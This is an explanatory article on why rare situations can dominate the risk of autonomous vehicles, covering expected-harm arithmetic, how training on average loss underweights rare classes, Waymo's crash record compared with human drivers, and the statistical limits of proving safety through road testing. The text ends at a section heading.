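# Rare-case failures in safety-critical autonomous systems: why low-frequency situations can matter more than their share of training data

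## How a rare situation can carry most of the risk

An automated driving system uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle without a person at the controls. Cameras, radar and laser scanners sense the road. Models trained on recorded driving identify lanes, vehicles and people, and help choose what the car does next. Nearly all of the recorded driving is uneventful, such as following another car, waiting at a light or keeping in lane. The recordings very rarely include a person standing in the car's path.

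Suppose an autonomous car turns a corner and finds a pedestrian in its path. Such scenes might make up a thousandth of those the car encounters and a thousandth of its models' training data. Whether a developer with limited time can reasonably give them low priority depends on how often the car gets them wrong and what happens to the pedestrian when it does.

### Exposure, failure and severity

Exposure is how often the system meets a given kind of situation. Failure probability is the chance that the system gets the situation wrong once it is in it. Severity is how much harm follows if it does. Multiply the three for each kind of situation, add up the products, and the result is the expected harm:

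expected harm = Σ (exposure × failure probability × severity)

Car makers already use a similar definition of risk. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). The probability of harm combines how often a vehicle meets a situation with how likely it is to fail there. Separating the two is useful because a change of route alters exposure, while a better model alters the chance of failure.

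In practice, engineers who follow ISO 26262 sort hazards into grades instead of multiplying numbers. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes an exposure scale from E0 ("almost never") to E4 ("very frequently") and a severity scale from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). A third grade, controllability, reflects whether the driver could still prevent harm. In a highly automated vehicle, controllability is generally set to its worst value because the person inside may be blind, untrained or otherwise unable to take over. For the same reason, the formula does not reduce the failure probability to account for human intervention.

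Exposure is harder to estimate than it looks. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) allows it to be either a rate (once an hour) or a share of driving time (1% of the time). The failure probability has to use the same basis, so a chance of failing per encounter must be paired with a count of encounters, not a percentage of driving time. Exposure also depends partly on the car. One earlier risk model estimated it from trips by experienced human drivers on a set route, but *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that exposure to a class of scenarios cannot be independent of the system driving the car. For example, a car that slows down early outside a school will have fewer children appear at short range than one that doesn't.

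Comparing rare and common situations only makes sense when the risks of both are added into the same total. Koopman and Widen observe that the car industry tends to take hazards one by one and reduce each until it looks acceptable, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require calculating the net risk of the whole vehicle. UL 4600, a newer standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding the risks up. It also counts damage to property and the environment, while ISO 26262 counts only injury to people.

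### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. Divide all driving into routine scenes and pedestrian scenes, and let the car meet a billion scenes.

| | Routine scenes | Pedestrian scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Failure probability | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm per failure | 1 unit | 100 units |
| Scenes met | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 999 | 1,000 |
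| Total harm | 999 units | 100,000 units |

Pedestrian scenes make up a thousandth of the driving but account for about half of the failures and 99% of the harm. An engineering team that halved the failure rate in pedestrian scenes would therefore remove 49.5% of the harm, while eliminating every failure in routine scenes would remove only 1%.

The rare situation carries most of the risk for two reasons. The car is a thousand times more likely to fail when a pedestrian is present, which offsets the rarity of those situations, so the two classes produce equal numbers of failures. The failures involving pedestrians are also more severe. Someone who counted only failures would split the budget evenly between the two classes.

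None of this follows from rarity. The rare class does more harm than the common one only when

(ratio of failure probabilities) × (ratio of severities) > (ratio of exposures)

where the first two ratios put the rare class on top and the last puts the common class on top. Here the pedestrian scenes are 999 times rarer, and their failures are 1,000 times likelier and 100 times worse, so they clear the bar a hundredfold. Now let the car improve until it fails in one pedestrian scene in 100,000. A billion scenes then bring 10 pedestrian failures and 1,000 units of harm, against 999 units from routine driving. The two classes are level. Let it improve again until it handles pedestrians as reliably as it handles everything else, and they carry about 9% of the harm, at which point the routine scenes deserve most of the attention. Plenty of rare situations are like that, or are simply harmless: a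 car that misreads an unusual billboard once a year has a rare failure and no safety problem.

Any argument for caring about a rare situation depends on how often the system fails in it, which is hard to estimate because the developer has few encounters to learn from. In a million scenes, the hypothetical car meets only about a thousand pedestrians. A car that fails with one pedestrian in a thousand would get through all of them without a failure about 37% of the time, and its log would then look the same as that of a car that fails a hundred times less often.

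Severity is easier to estimate, at least for human drivers. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), the American road-safety regulator's annual fact sheet, reports that pedestrians made up 3% of the people injured in traffic crashes in 2024 and 18% of those killed. That is about one death for every ten injuries among pedestrians and one for every 73 among everyone else, so the pedestrian rate is roughly seven times as high. This ratio can't directly test the invented factor of 100, because most routine failures would be scrapes or needless braking and would injure no one. But if 7 replaces 100 in the table, the pedestrian scenes still account for about 88% of the harm, so the conclusion does not depend on the severity figure alone.

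The label "pedestrian" also covers crashes with very different fatality rates. The Governors Highway Safety Association's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026) breaks American pedestrian crashes since 2019 into types. Only 1.1% of crashes with a turning vehicle were fatal, compared with 56.7% of crashes with someone crossing an expressway. People who darted into the road account for 36,699 crashes with a 6% fatality rate, or about 2,200 deaths. Expressway crossings account for only 4,170 crashes but slightly more deaths, about 2,360. These real figures show the same pattern as the worked example, but they cover only the later part of the chain, because exposure and failure have already happened by the time of a crash. No one can say with confidence how often drivers meet people on foot without hitting them because, as the Association notes, the United States has no good national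 figure for miles walked.

### Why training on the average gives rare classes little weight

The models inside a driving system learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is on one training example. The usual target is the average loss, the mean over all examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, write it for *m* examples, with each loss between 0 and 1, as

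average loss = (1/*m*) × (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss*ₘ*)

Every example counts once, so every kind of situation counts in proportion to its frequency. If a class makes up a share *p* of the data, the sum splits into two parts:

average loss = (1 − *p*) × (mean loss on everything else) + *p* × (mean loss on the class)

The mean loss on the class cannot exceed 1, so the class can add at most *p*. With pedestrians at 0.1% of the examples, a model that gets every pedestrian wrong and everything else right has an average loss of 0.001. It is 99.9% accurate. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler put the point generally: once the error a developer is willing to accept is larger than the rare class's share, a model can meet the target and still err on most of that class. (Many loss functions used in practice have no ceiling, and a confidently wrong answer can cost several units, so *p* is then a guide to the size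 of the contribution and not a strict limit.)

In *Driving The Long Tail*, written for the driving-technology company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road facing oncoming traffic. Even if a system fails every time it meets such a scene, the scene's contribution to the training objective is only on the order of its tiny probability, so training does little to correct the failure. The scene can count for much more in the harm formula. If the fallen rider appears once in 100 million scenes, a billion scenes would include ten such failures. At the invented costs in the table, those would cause 1,000 units of harm, as much as all the routine driving combined.

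Average loss ignores severity as well as giving rare cases little weight. Mislabelling a patch of sky as a building can count as much as mislabelling a child as tarmac. In principle, developers could multiply each example's loss by the harm that the error would do, which would make the average an estimate of expected harm. More often, they weight by scarcity, which is easier to measure. In semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel in an image a class such as road, building or person, *RAHF-Net* (2026) raises the penalty for errors on under-represented classes, because road and building pixels fill most of a driving image. This helps with pedestrians, but also with poles, because weights based on frequency don't account for the difference in harm. Others would train on maximal loss, the error on the worst example or scenario class, instead of the average.

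An experiment with Volkswagen data shows how much class frequencies matter. In *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 19,800 street images in which drivable road outnumbered people by more than a hundred pixels to one. They kept the training the same and changed only how the final label is chosen. Normally, the network gives each pixel a probability for every class, and the pixel is assigned the most probable one. Their alternative first divides each probability by how common the class is at that spot in the training images, then picks the largest result. If the network rates a pixel as 90% road and 5% person, and road is a hundred times more common there, the usual rule labels the pixel as road and the alternative labels it as person.

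On 200 test images, the ordinary rule recovered an average of 48% of a person's area, and the corrected rule recovered 73%. The network had evidently learned a good deal about people that the ordinary rule discarded. But the corrected rule also produced more false alarms. The images contained 368 separate patches of people; the ordinary rule marked 289 patches and the corrected rule marked 857. Precision on people, the share of marked area that was right, fell from 61% to 37%. A car that braked for all 857 patches would create a different danger, and those false alarms would count in the routine column of the table, where exposure is very large.

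Weighting the classes also does not reduce noise in training. Networks learn in small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. If pedestrians make up 0.1% of the examples, only about one batch of 64 in every sixteen contains one, and the rest adjust the model without any. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) assume that only a small fraction ρ of the data, the crashes and near misses, carries a useful safety signal, and that the effect of ordinary driving averages out to zero. Leaving out the ordinary data then leaves the average step unchanged but reduces its variance by a factor of at least 1/ρ. For events that make up a millionth of the data, that factor is at least a million. The result also assumes that individual examples affect the model about as strongly in ordinary scenes as in critical ones, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early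 in training. They see the same difficulty in medical diagnosis and aircraft collision avoidance.

### Rare on which roads

How rare pedestrians are depends on which roads the system uses. ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262 that covers the limits of a system working as designed, calls the specific conditions under which a system is meant to function its operational design domain. The domain may specify streets, speeds, weather and hours. Changing it changes every exposure in the formula.

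People were scarce in Chan and colleagues' data partly because Volkswagen had recorded motorways and country roads as well as towns. Cityscapes, a widely used public collection, contains only urban streets, and people appear in it far more often. If a model trained on the Volkswagen data were sold for city driving, people, its most important class, would be rarer in its training data than on the streets where it operates.

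A car on a motorway mostly has to keep its lane and its distance and, as Lee's *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (2025) notes, is unlikely to meet pedestrians or cyclists. Self-driving projects therefore often started on motorways. Yet the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars could drive on them under supervision by 2013, opened driverless motorway rides to the public only in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called the task "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Axios, *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars*, 2025). One reason, according to Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann, is that critical events happen less often on motorways, so the company has fewer chances to expose its system to them and prove how it copes (CleanTechnica, *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway*, 2025, quoting TechCrunch). To make up for this, Waymo used closed tracks and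 simulation.

The risk to pedestrians on motorways is substantial even though few people walk there. American law generally keeps pedestrians off interstates, but 16.6% of the 2024 pedestrian deaths for which the road type is known, 1,162 people, happened on interstates and freeways. According to the Governors Highway Safety Association, these pedestrians tend to be stranded motorists who have left their cars, construction workers, first responders and tow-truck drivers. A developer who wrote "no pedestrians" into the operational design domain would be following the law but overlooking people the car could meet. Koopman and Widen add that a driverless car has to enforce the limits of its domain itself. A human pilot can decide not to fly into a storm, but a car with no driver needs a safe response when conditions suddenly take it outside its domain.

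### Three things called edge cases

People in the industry call these situations "edge cases", but they define the term differently. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, collects several definitions. Some require the situation to be rare, while others only require it to be new. Some reserve "corner case" for an unlucky combination of normal conditions, such as high speed, poor visibility and a sharp bend, though many authors use the two terms interchangeably. The most useful definition here is from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who describes an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as something missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not people find it odd.

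That definition separates two kinds of rarity that are easy to confuse. Rarity on the road lowers exposure, while rarity in the training data raises the probability of failure. Situations that are rare on the road are usually rare in the data too, because the data come from roads, but the two can differ, and the calculated risk depends on both.

Most people picture rare objects, such as the stop signs Koopman has seen at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. Ordinary data collection will miss such objects, just as a record of a million tickets for the American Powerball lottery will almost certainly contain no grand prize, because the odds of winning one are about 1 in 292 million. Anyone who estimated the value of a ticket from that record would leave out the largest payout. Koopman calls a severe crash an inverse lottery win. Each rare object has a very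 small exposure, so it matters to the total risk only if its severity is high or if there are many others like it, which together form what statisticians call a heavy tail.

Rare combinations are harder to spot because each element is familiar. In Koopman's example, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set contains thousands of poles, signs and people, so a check for missing objects would find no gap. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and thirty yes-or-no features of a scene allow more than a billion.

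Training data can also lack common situations. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had not been trained in rain or near construction sites, where yellow raincoats and work vests are common. Exposure and failure probability are both high in such cases, so by the formula this combination carries the most risk. It is also the easiest to fix, because examples are plentiful.

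In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case as a new observation whose probability under the training data is close to zero, either because it contains an unfamiliar object or because the whole image has changed, as in fog. They point to an earlier catalogue that listed the traffic jam as an anomaly while BMW and Daimler were selling automated systems that worked only in traffic jams. Under their definition, a situation stops being a corner case as soon as the developer adds it to the training data.

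A situation that is common in the training data can still be dangerous. Schmidt and colleagues allow for failures that scarce data does not cause. A street lined with parked cars may appear in the training data ten thousand times, and a child can still step out from between two of them. The camera could not have seen the child, however many such streets the model had trained on. Schmidt and colleagues mention the same remedy that driving instructors teach, which is to slow down near parked cars. Koopman, by contrast, says that any mistake by a vehicle without an equipment fault is an edge case by definition, which would attribute every such error to scarce data before anyone had investigated it.

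## The view that the driving record can show safety

To use the expected-harm formula, a developer needs an exposure, a failure probability and a severity for every kind of situation, and nobody has a complete list of the kinds. Counting crashes doesn't require one. A fleet that drives enough miles on public roads meets each kind of situation about as often as it occurs there, so the fleet's crashes per mile, sorted by severity, reflect all three factors.

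The crash count also covers situations that nobody thought of. If a car makes mistakes around construction workers holding stop signs, the resulting crashes are counted even if no engineer imagined that situation. The count also includes the effects of the car's own habits, without anyone having to predict them. Slowing down outside schools can lower the count, while stopping abruptly in traffic and getting hit from behind raises it. Waymo makes a similar argument on its public safety hub. It says that its cars drive millions of miles a week and regularly meet pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights, and that a system that couldn't handle them would not have a low crash rate.

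This view is consistent with rare situations carrying much of the risk. Its supporters claim that a long enough driving record already includes those situations, so their argument depends on how long the record must be.

### How many miles without a failure

Suppose a car fails at a constant rate of *F* per mile, and what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which for small *F* is very close to e^(−*Fn*). If cars that fail at rate *F* would have only a 5% chance of such a clean run, then a clean run supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below *F*. Setting e^(−*Fn*) equal to 1 minus the confidence and solving for *n* gives the zero-failure rule:

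miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure rate

If a fleet drives n miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. To show with that confidence that failures happen less than once in a million miles, the fleet needs to drive about three million miles without one.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this rule to American traffic deaths. The human rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could show that it matched the human injury rate by driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which would take two months.

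The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes the fleet causes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its fatality rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. The relative error of a count shrinks with the square root of the count, so the fleet would have to record (1.96 / 0.2)² deaths, or about 96. At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

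Showing that a fleet is safer than people, when it is only somewhat safer, takes even longer. With *H* for the human rate and λ for the fleet's, their formula is

miles needed = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ))²

The 1.645 sets the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A fleet that is 20% better than people would need to drive 11 billion miles to show it, which would take the hundred cars about five centuries. The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so smaller improvements take far more miles to prove, with a 5% improvement requiring 215 billion.

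Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. That was reasonable in 2016, when Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Their formulas still hold, but Waymo now drives far more. It added about 50 million driverless miles from April through June 2026, and at that pace it covers 275 million miles in about sixteen months.

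The size of the improvement matters just as much. If a fleet's fatality rate were 80% below the human one, about 580 million miles would give it a better than 80% chance of showing that it was safer. Human drivers would be expected to have about six deaths over that distance, so a fleet with two or fewer would be shown to be safer at 95% confidence. Driving 580 million miles would take three years at the 2026 pace, while the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement would still take more than fifty. One part of the 2016 conclusion still holds. Waymo accumulated most of its record by running a taxi service, so the evidence came after the decision to let the cars drive alone.

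### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo's hub covers rider-only miles, which are driven on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. Its crash data comes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company operating automated vehicles. For the human benchmark, Waymo uses police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and calculates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

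A comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates can easily mislead if it counts different things for each. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and hits a human-driven car has the same record as either of those drivers, but an analyst who compared its one crash per 100 miles with their one per 200 would call it twice as dangerous. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both robotaxis and human-driven cars.

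People also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report all of its own, so the hub raises the human injury rate to compensate. It does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way. It does adjust every benchmark for location, because robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts where people crash more. The hub counts crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits a Waymo at a red light.

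The reporting rules can also change. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it would drop the comparison for property damage because no data on human drivers used the new threshold.

The newest figures, announced in September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The observed and expected counts below are calculated from the hub's published rates, percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated on the assumption that the benchmark is exact and that Waymo's crashes occur randomly at a constant rate.

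| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Treating the benchmark as exact barely affects the intervals, because the benchmark is based on billions of human miles and nearly all the statistical noise comes from Waymo's own small counts. The most striking figure, the reduction in serious crashes, is also the noisiest, since it is based on only three crashes and would have been 91% with five.

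The last row covers the rare class from the worked example. Filling it in did not require knowing how many pedestrians the cars met, or how many of them were children or wore yellow raincoats.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 241 airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 12, or 95% fewer. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 57 and 34, or only 41% fewer. A self-driving car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car ahead.

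Peer-reviewed studies have applied these methods at smaller mileages. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* that Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.1 million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. That is only about three crashes where human drivers would have had twenty. The same group's 2025 study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to Boing Boing (2025).

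### An independent count

Waymo's own researchers produced both of those studies, and critics have asked for more independent evaluation (Quartz, 2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled the reporting problem differently. They tried to remove the robotaxi crashes that a person would never have reported, instead of estimating the human crashes that never reach the police.

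The three researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or weren't really crashes, which left 736. They read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. Only 22% met that standard, including the doubtful cases.

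Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That is a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the reduction was 81% (interval 68% to 89%).

Both analyses find that Waymo has the lower crash rate, but they differ on how dangerous human drivers are. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while the figure on Waymo's hub is 6.71. The gap arises partly because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and uses police reports without adjustment, while Waymo's gives most weight to the streets where its cars operate and adds unreported crashes. The choice of benchmark greatly changes the size of the benefit, but Waymo's own rate in the city, counting every reported injury,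 is 0.67 per million miles, 47% below even the lower benchmark.

Another part of the injury result does not come from driving skill. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so they had no occupants who could be injured. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

Estimates quickly become uncertain when a category contains few crashes. The IIHS study found three Waymo crashes involving cyclists, a rate 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. The hub, which covers five times the mileage and uses a different benchmark, shows 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes.

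Waymo is so far the only company that could be included in this comparison, because no other company publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and American law does not require it. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes that met the same standard, but Teoh and colleagues could not turn them into a rate. In IIHS's announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the federal system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

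### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths requires 275 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's cars have driven nearly that far, 271 million miles, but they have not passed the test because they have been in some fatal crashes.

Waymo robotaxis had been involved in three fatal crashes by late August 2026 and were not considered at fault in any of them, according to the Denver newspaper Westword. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles, including an empty Waymo, at a San Francisco traffic light and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that it was the first fatal crash in the United States to involve a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, followed in September 2025. In August 2026, another vehicle in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an unoccupied Waymo (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo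 involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*).

A fair comparison includes these crashes even though someone else caused them, because the human rate also includes drivers who were not at fault. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 fatal-crash involvements in 222 billion human miles, or one per 45 million. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Two of the three known crashes happened in that period and in the hub's cities. Drivers no safer than average would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result favours Waymo but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful.

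The Dallas crash also illustrates how driving on real roads can reveal situations that few people would have put on a list of scenarios in advance. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and ordinary driving has now produced that situation at least twice.

### What a clean record leaves open

The zero-failure rule can also be used in reverse. If a type of event has never happened in *n* miles, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* per mile at 95% confidence. For 271 million miles, that is about once in 90 million miles.

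At Waymo's 2026 pace, such an event would happen about twice a year. If the same system drove the nearly three trillion miles that Americans drive annually, the event would happen about 33,000 times a year. If each one killed one person, this unseen type of failure would cause about as many deaths as all American traffic crashes did in 2013.

The limit applies to one type of event chosen beforehand and should not be applied separately to every failure anyone can imagine. A hundred different types, each occurring once in 90 million miles, would have produced about 300 events in Waymo's record. If they caused serious injuries, the hub would show hundreds of serious crashes, but it shows three. Allowing for chance, the true rate from all causes together, including causes nobody has yet seen, is unlikely to be above nine in 271 million miles, compared with 58 for human drivers. The record can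 therefore limit the combined rate of rare failures, even if any one type is too rare to appear in it. This is the best argument for safety from the driving record, and it holds for any outcome common enough to count.

The case for relying on the driving record is weaker where one failure could do exceptional harm. The hub classifies a crash by its worst injury, so a collision that seriously hurt one person and a collision with a full bus would each add one to the count. The calculation also assumes that failures arrive independently. Cars in a fleet share software, so a faulty update or a cyberattack, which Kalra and Paddock listed among the new risks, could cause many crashes in an afternoon after years of safe driving.

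A crash record also omits dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash. Waymo's robotaxis have illegally passed stopped school buses, and such a violation is counted only if the car hits someone. And if society wanted the level of reliability required of critical aircraft systems, showing it under the rule would take far more miles than any fleet could drive.

### New software and new cities

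The formulas treat the fleet as one driver with a constant failure rate. In practice, Waymo keeps changing the software, and the hub pools data from every release. Strictly speaking, each release is a new driver with no record. If a release stayed in service for a quarter and drove 50 million miles, its record alone could show only that a type of event not seen in that time happens less than once in about 17 million miles.

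Waymo argues for pooling mileage across software versions because splitting it would leave too few crashes to analyse, and because researchers studying automatic emergency braking routinely combine different manufacturers' systems. These reasons make the combined record a fair measure of the programme as a whole. Whether the record also applies to a new update depends on how closely that update resembles earlier versions, which can't be determined from total mileage.

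The benefit has lasted, though. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 92% for serious injuries, 83% for airbag deployments and 82% for all injuries. An update from Waymo (2026) at 220 million miles reported 94%, 82% and 82% for the same measures, and the latest figures are 95%, 82% and 82%. Each total includes the earlier miles, so the figures would be somewhat stable anyway. But the newest 100 million miles make up more than a third of the total. If Waymo's cars had driven them no better than people do, the reduction for all injuries would have dropped from 82% to about 51%.

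Serious injuries follow the same pattern, though there are fewer cases. The published percentages fit a count of three at each of those totals. That would mean no new serious crashes in 100 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about twenty. The count may rise, because Waymo takes the severity from police reports and some arrive late. Teoh and colleagues note that a 2017 IIHS study had already found Google's cars crashing 64% less than people. Nine years later, after software rewrites and expansion into wider service areas, the figure was little changed at 68%.

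Expansion into new places raises a similar problem. In 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo has had about 7 injury crashes, compared with about 55 expected under its human benchmark, and that difference is already persuasive. It has had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by chance. The driving record in a new city can therefore show whether a fleet reduces common harms within months, but it takes years to show this for the worst harms.

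The record contains little or no data on some conditions. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it does not test Waymo's freeway service, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to new locations or other companies. Waymo also decides beforehand whether a release is ready, using a safety case rather than the crash comparison. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use, and Waymo later uses the crash record to check whether that argument was right.

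## The view that testing cannot show enough and safety must be argued from design

Many reliability engineers see no workable alternative to Waymo's approach of making the safety case first and checking it later against the crash record. They argue that the worst failures are too rare for any test before deployment to measure their frequency, so confidence has to come mainly from how people designed and checked the system. This view grew out of aviation, where target failure rates are far lower than any that a robotaxi company has tried to demonstrate.

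### Where one in a billion comes from

In aircraft certification, the more harm a failure would do, the less likely it must be. The worst failures, which would stop an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely, must be "extremely improbable". In 1988 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defined this as so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type.

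In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2009) turns that phrase into a number. He considers an aircraft type with 100 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million flight hours in total. If engineers find ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, there are 100 such failures. To expect none of them in ten million hours, the engineers have to keep the probability of each to about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

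European regulators reached the same figure from accident records. Their advisory text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, attributes about a tenth of serious accidents to aircraft systems and limits such accidents to one in ten million flight hours in total. It then assumes, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could bring it down. Dividing the limit equally among them gives one in a billion flight hours for each, as the training company Sassofia (2024) explains. Europe's aviation safety agency plans to apply the same figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

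The target therefore applies to each failure condition, and the aircraft as a whole is allowed a total rate a hundred times higher. Human drivers are not very far from that total rate. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is one death in 3.7 million hours, compared with the aircraft limit of one system-caused accident in ten million hours (though an airliner crash kills many more people). The big difference is that aviation limits each failure condition separately, while a driving record mainly limits the combined rate.

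At the same speed, Waymo's 271 million miles come to about 11 million hours. Under the zero-failure rule, Waymo would have to drive three billion hours, or 75 billion miles, without a particular type of failure to show that it happens less than once in a billion hours. At Waymo's 2026 pace, that would take about 375 years.

### How long a life test would take

The standard calculation for aircraft software dates from 1993 and comes from two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered life testing, in which engineers run copies of a system under real operating conditions and record when they fail. Their example system has a probability of 10⁻⁹ of failing during a 10-hour mission. If it fails at a constant rate, its mean time to failure is

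10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

Testing *n* copies at once divides the expected wait for the first failure by *n*.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Even the 114-year figure is optimistic, because a single failure is very weak evidence of the failure rate. Under the zero-failure rule, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence.

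The required test time is much shorter for systems that seldom have to act. A flight-control computer processes new inputs at least ten times a second, so each mission contains hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. If a system received one input a day and testers could run a test case every tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 months. Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure probability of about one in 10,000, and notes that engineers have tested a nuclear reactor's protection system this way. An emergency brake that acts rarely is closer to the reactor system, while the software that steers a car is closer to the flight computer.

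Larger fleets also shorten the wait. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2025) objected that Kalra and Paddock had no reason to assume a fleet of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover their 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A fleet that did all of America's driving would cover 75 billion miles in nine days.

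Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, answered that this solves a different problem. His reply appears in a later message from Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The FAA has ample evidence in retrospect that most large airliners are safe, but at certification it must decide whether a new type will be like them or will be one of the few that kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design. Someone must likewise decide to put 100,000 cars on the road before those cars can produce evidence.

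### What a clean run predicts

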